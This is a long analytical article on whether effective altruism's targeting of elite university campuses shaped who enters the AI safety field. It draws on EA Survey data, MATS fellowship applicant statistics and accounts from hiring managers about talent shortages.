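Hazem Hassan, who restarted the group, had found EA while still at school. When he arrived at Penn and joined the group's online chat, nobody was there. He planned to become an entrepreneur and give money away, but reading forecasts of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe made him consider working on AI safety instead.

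Evan Osgood, another Penn student, became convinced the summer before his last year of high school. In 2022, the Atlas Fellowship chose him as one of 100 students from more than 4,000 applicants. The fellowship was a camp in Berkeley, with scholarships of up to $50,000, where AI alignment researchers talked about their work. Osgood now studies attacks on language models with a Penn professor. Samuel Ratnam, who also attended Atlas, credits another high-school programme with making him "AI safety-pilled". He later returned to that programme as a facilitator and tried to persuade others.

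These three first heard of AI safety before university. Osgood's case suggests that a strong campus can still offer a professor to do research with. Three students in a magazine article cannot establish how common it is to hear of AI safety before university, and no published survey appears to show where recent entrants first heard of it. But campus groups probably matter less for introducing people to AI safety than they did in 2021. By May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, Mukobi was already overhearing students discuss AI safety in Stanford's computer science building.

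Recruiting students earlier does not avoid the problems of campus recruitment. An Atlas participant, whom the magazine calls Alice, recalled that an instructor took her away from the party on the last night to argue that biology might explain why men did better in EA. Two other men had challenged her feminist views during the two weeks, and afterwards she limited her contact with the movement. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the EA group at Toronto, found the ideas interesting but resigned because she disliked "how instrumental I felt". She thought the mentors CEA had connected her with were too keen to win converts.

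Hassan also cites the multiplier effect as a reason to run a club, though he wants the club to be fun too. If he decides to work on AI safety, Penn could lose its organiser the same way it did before.

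## Whether the strategy narrowed AI safety's pool of people

If CEA's choice of campuses narrowed AI safety, a larger share of the field should come from those campuses than would have otherwise. Nobody can check this directly, because no public data appear to show where people in AI safety studied. The available figures for EA can't be used instead, because many EA members work on global health or animal welfare, and many people now enter AI safety without going through EA.

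### Who is in effective altruism

In the most recent EA Survey, from 2024, 1,652 of the 2,078 respondents named at least one university they had attended. Oxford was the most common, at 4.7%, followed by Cambridge at 3.5% and Harvard at 2.4%. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one of the top 200. People in the movement are therefore far more likely than graduates in general to have attended an elite university, but most of these respondents had not attended one in the top 25.

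The share of effective altruism survey respondents who attended Oxford or Cambridge does not seem to have grown since CEA drew up its list. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 7.7% of those who named an undergraduate university had gone to one of the two, and 6.8% to the Ivy League. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that 8.7% of respondents had attended Oxford or Cambridge for any degree. In 2024, the two universities' combined share was 8.2%. The questions changed slightly, so small differences mean little. The focus university programme was also too short to have changed the whole movement's membership much.

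Many members joined too late for an undergraduate group to have reached them. The median respondent in 2024 first got involved at 24, and recent joiners did so at about 28 on average. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024. That may mean fewer students are joining, or only that fewer answer surveys, since the total number of respondents fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024.

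The only figures on family background are from 2020, when 17.2% of respondents were the first generation of their family to attend university. The share was 20.5% among those living in the UK and 11.5% among those living in the United States. By comparison, 33% of American students in 2011–2012 had parents who had not attended college. Rethink Priorities warned that this American student share had been falling for years, and that some respondents living in the United States had studied elsewhere. But 11.5% is also lower than the roughly 15% it found for Harvard, so the universities members attended may not fully explain the movement's class make-up.

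The survey is not a random sample of EA, because nobody has a list of all its members. It reaches people who follow EA websites and newsletters and are willing to answer, and it probably misses many who are less engaged. It therefore cannot establish that 30% of all members attended a top-25 university. But it does show that EA has at least 300 members from universities outside the top 200, and it can show changes over time if the same kinds of people keep answering.

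### Who is in AI safety

MATS, the research fellowship that began at Stanford, has published detailed figures on its applicants. The table combines application counts and education levels from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) with gender figures from its *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026). It omits the education figure for summer 2026 because that cohort's categories add up to only 75%.

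| Cohort | Completed applications | Women, among those who gave a gender | Doctoral level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | Not available | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 24% | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 27% | 27% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 29% | 28% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 31% | Not available |

The pool has grown and become less male. It also became more highly educated, at least until last winter. In summer 2026, 7.0% of the women and 8.3% of the men met the mentors' standard, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

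The people already in the field were more likely to be men than the people entering it. In winter 2023–24, MATS scholars included about four men for every woman, and MATS mentors about 12. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about nine men for every woman among roughly 125 researchers working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. One reader suspected that the survey had mostly reached junior people, which would make it a poor guide to the field's leaders.

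Elite campuses are unlikely to have caused this gender imbalance, because about half of their undergraduates are women. A better explanation is that AI safety draws people from fields such as software engineering and physics, where about 80% of people are men. Among 719 MATS applicants in 2024, men were especially likely to be interested in working out what happens inside AI models, and women in AI governance.

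Fellows vary widely in career stage. MATS reported that 28% of its 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 had a doctorate or were studying for one, 30% had reached master's level and 38% bachelor's level. Almost half were still students, and a campus group could have introduced the others to AI safety earlier, but the fellowship was clearly not just a next step for undergraduates.

None of these sources names the fellows' universities. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists academic background among the questions its data could still help answer. MATS (2026) ran 31 analyses of its own selection, but none appears to include a count of universities. There seem to be no such figures for the safety teams at AI companies or the UK AI Security Institute either. Data on fellows' nationalities are also missing. People who say AI safety is full of Oxford and Stanford graduates may be right, but they are relying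 on personal impressions.

### The comparison with AI research

AI companies and doctoral programmes were recruiting from top universities long before CEA had a list of target universities. A safety team made up mostly of Stanford graduates might therefore look the same if EA had never existed.

Stanford ranks first by a wide margin among the universities where OpenAI's employees studied, followed by Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, according to Briefly's *New ranking*. Harvard, Cornell and UCLA also rank high. The ranking covers the whole company, and Stanford and Berkeley benefit from being near OpenAI. Four of these seven universities were on CEA's 2021 list, but Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and UCLA were not.

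One way to test whether CEA's groups changed who entered AI safety is to compare where safety staff and other researchers at the same companies studied. If the groups had an effect, graduates of Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and UCLA should be less common on safety teams than among the other researchers, and graduates of Harvard and Oxford more common. If the two sets of staff have similar backgrounds, the companies' ordinary recruitment probably explains where safety staff studied. Anyone with access to staff profiles could make this comparison, but nobody seems to have published it.

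Research papers allow a rougher comparison. In *The state of global AI safety research*, ETO, a project that tracks scientific publishing, counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the biggest producers. Carnegie Mellon was never on CEA's list of focus universities, and most of the articles appeared before that list existed.

AI safety looks narrower by country than AI research as a whole. American authors contributed to 40% of the safety articles, European authors to 19% and Chinese authors to 12%. Among the most cited articles, the American share was 58%. ETO found that Chinese authors were less common in AI safety than in other areas of AI, although its data leave out articles with no English title or abstract. ETO also defined safety broadly, including algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning, so many of these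 authors would not think of themselves as part of the field that EA groups recruit for. The imbalance is real, but CEA's list did not cause it, because the imbalance existed before the list.

Universities also appear to connect the field more than companies do. *What holds AI safety together?*, a preliminary study of co-authorship in 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, found that universities were the most central institutions and that the leading AI companies were surprisingly insular. A field that depends this much on academic computer science will share some of that discipline's concentration at elite universities, regardless of what student clubs do.

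EA may have broadened the range of academic backgrounds in the field. Computer science and mathematics were the most common subjects among respondents to the 2019 EA Survey, but economics came third and philosophy fifth, and AI companies rarely recruit technical staff from either. A campus EA group is more likely than a machine learning laboratory to interest a philosophy student in AI. Some researchers in the 2024 alignment survey wanted more people from psychology, neuroscience, law and philosophy, and one complained that the field was dominated by computer scientists who knew little about human nature.

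### How much the groups could have changed

In 2023, Open Philanthropy repeated its survey of people in promising careers. Of the 329 respondents, 25% named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers, more than named 80,000 Hours. The published summary does not separate these groups by campus, but in the 2020 survey, groups at 15 top universities received 80% to 88% of all the credit given to university groups. If that share held in 2023, about a fifth of the respondents counted a group at a top university among their biggest influences. The respondents worked on several kinds of catastrophic risk, not only AI, and mostly described influences from 2020 to 2022.

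Suppose 100 people enter AI safety, a fifth of them through groups at top universities, and 24 of the other 80 attended the same universities but entered some other way. Graduates of top universities then make up 44% of the entrants. If half of the 20 who came through the groups would have entered anyway, there would have been 90 entrants without the groups, 34 of them (38%) from top universities. In this example, the groups raise the share from top universities by six percentage points, but the same 56 people from other universities enter with or without them.

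This changes if the field has room for only 100 people. Without the groups, others would have filled the ten extra places. If they had resembled the rest of the entrants, about 62 people from other universities would have got in instead of 56. These numbers are invented, apart from the 20, but they illustrate the difference between two complaints that critics often combine. Recruiting at Harvard can make a field more elite, but it excludes other people only when places are scarce.

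Places are scarcer at some stages than at others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but that many also take fewer people than they have room for. A programme with empty places is rejecting people because it doubts they are good enough, so one more applicant from Harvard does not displace anyone. Jobs are more limited, because employers can take only as many beginners as their senior staff can supervise.

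The assumption that half would have entered anyway is the hardest to check. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance when he was a student at Cambridge. He made friends through the university's EA group and lists it among the things that changed his mind. But he had come across EA online at 14, attended a summer programme linked to the community before university, and later had a careers call with 80,000 Hours. Even he probably could not say which of these were necessary.

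### The people employers cannot find

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. He found that many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but there were too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations therefore hired only people who could work well almost immediately without much guidance. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that employers most wanted people who could lead work independently.

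Fast growth would have caused some of this shortage wherever the recruits had studied. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Even if everyone from 2022 had stayed, they would have made up only 36% of the field in 2025. Some newcomers had experience from other fields, but few could have had long experience in AI safety.

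Recruiting students probably worsened the shortage of managers, since someone who joined a campus group as a first-year in 2021 is now about 23 or 24. A student at Ohio State would be the same age, so recruiting at more universities would not have produced more managers, though spending money to find experienced researchers might have.

AI may be making junior recruits less useful. The organisations Teichman spoke to expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Experienced engineers were getting much more out of AI coding tools than beginners, because they noticed badly designed code that beginners tended to accept. This weakens the case for recruiting undergraduates on any campus, unless they can gain experience quickly.

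AI companies also have two staff shortages that have little to do with which campuses had an EA group. The first is of engineers who can put safety research into products without making the models worse at other things. Outsiders can hardly practise this, since it depends on a company's own systems, and the companies mostly fill such jobs from their existing engineering staff. The second is of people with information security skills. Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board called for these skills, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, but very few programmes train people for such jobs.

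CEA's choices may have contributed more to the shortage of people for policy work. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that employers struggled to find people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. CEA's 2024 pilot left out Georgetown in Washington, LSE, and Hong Kong, and included no university in the European Union or Asia. Some government jobs require citizenship, so an able Yale graduate cannot always replace a German one.

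Still, adding those campuses would have met only part of the need. Teichman found that technically strong candidates often did not know which government agencies existed or how policy gets made, and that people learn much of this only by working in government. But Barnes reports that one to three years of policy experience is plenty. A student who joined a group at Georgetown in 2021 could have that much by now, so a policy-focused campus might already have been producing people with enough experience.

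Operations jobs are hard to fill for a different reason. They can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Employers usually choose between young people who care about AI risk and experienced managers who do not. Most fellowships select for research ability, so a good manager has few ways to learn about the field and often needs personal connections to get a job in it. Student organisers have practised running things, but most want to become researchers, partly because research usually pays better.

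That post's author had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on what MATS and a few funders had published. Readers particularly disputed the claim that almost no groups outside AI safety have experience building a field. One pointed to the environmental movement, and to labour, religious and voter registration movements, which together employ tens of thousands of organisers, and suggested that AI safety was looking in the wrong places. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* made the same complaint about hiring, arguing that the field made no visible effort to learn from established industries.

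The campus strategy may have contributed to this inward habit, since people who entered through friends and student clubs are likely to look for colleagues there. The habit also affects who hands out the money. An estimated 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some became grantmakers soon after leaving university. One grantmaker defended this, saying it was usually safer to train a committed young person than to hire an experienced outsider who might not share the field's aims.

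For people outside Britain and the United States, where the jobs are is probably a bigger obstacle than where the student groups are. One reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most fellowships and jobs were in the West and that the few open to applicants everywhere were for technical people. MATS runs mainly in Berkeley and London. The EA movement is more spread out, with about 45% of respondents to its 2019 survey living outside both countries. A new group in Nairobi or São Paulo could introduce more students to AI safety, but many of them would still need a visa or a remote job.

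### What the wider routes have achieved

Several of the employers in Barnes's survey said that, for jobs other than technical research, talented people or those with one to three years of relevant experience could learn what they needed about AI from one of BlueDot's open online courses or a fellowship. This could help a civil servant or an accountant who never met an EA group. There appear to be no figures on how many people have gone straight from such a course into a job.

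Ryan Kidd, who has helped to lead MATS since late 2022, reached that position from a university that CEA never listed as a focus. He helped to organise the EA group at the University of Queensland while studying for a doctorate in physics, and took the first AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Two research institutes rejected him before he joined MATS's pilot round. He credits a workshop in Berkeley with bringing him over from Australia and introducing him to funders and researchers. His route still depended on programmes that people at Cambridge and Stanford had built.

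Remote research programmes have also led some people to the most competitive fellowships. Among 218 MATS alumni, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found 13 direct links between MATS and SPAR, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. Most of these people probably did the remote programme first, since it is easier to get into. Only 15% of the MATS alumni had done any earlier fellowship, but the true share is probably higher because the data come from LinkedIn, where people often leave out less prestigious programmes.

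About 80% of the alumni in the same dataset were still working in AI safety. This suggests that fellowships keep people in the field, but the author made the estimate quickly and without a formal definition of AI safety work. Several readers found the figure surprisingly high.

Mid-career professionals have had a harder time entering AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and operations. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. This seems at odds with employers' claims that they are desperate for experience, unless they mean experience within AI safety. Several organisations now advise such professionals, including Successif and High Impact Professionals, but there seem to be no published figures on how many people they have placed.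 *Talent Constraints* found nothing for professionals that operates on the scale of student groups.

MATS has been trying to widen its intake. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) invited applications from policy professionals and from technical researchers with no background in machine learning, and said it was looking for people the usual routes might overlook. Wider advertising will help such people only if the selection process can recognise them. In the MATS analysis, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind of reference. Having such a reference was only modestly related to mentors' later ratings, and other parts of the application mostly accounted for that relationship.

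Other ways of choosing applicants are not very accurate either. Everything in the applications together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. A programming test predicted who got in but not who did well. The test may still have been useful, because MATS could compare ratings only for the people it accepted, most of whom were good programmers. But these results suggest that MATS rejects many people who would have done as well as those it takes.

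Pay also affects who can use these routes, since people with savings can more easily accept a low stipend, wherever they studied. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour in winter 2023–24, which let it accept about 18 more scholars. Its alumni had said in a survey that they would have taken part for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% would have done so for nothing. MATS acknowledged that the survey could not include anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low, and it had heard of one such person.

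More entry routes will not lead to more jobs unless employers can absorb the people who take them. *Talent Constraints* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025. Some will do more than one fellowship, and others will return to their old careers. When many candidates compete for few supervisors, employers rely on recommendations from people they trust. Teichman found that having worked with a candidate, or hearing a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. He suggested that mentors give every fellow a structured evaluation of their judgement, speed and independence, which would give fellows with no contacts at a famous university evidence that employers believe.
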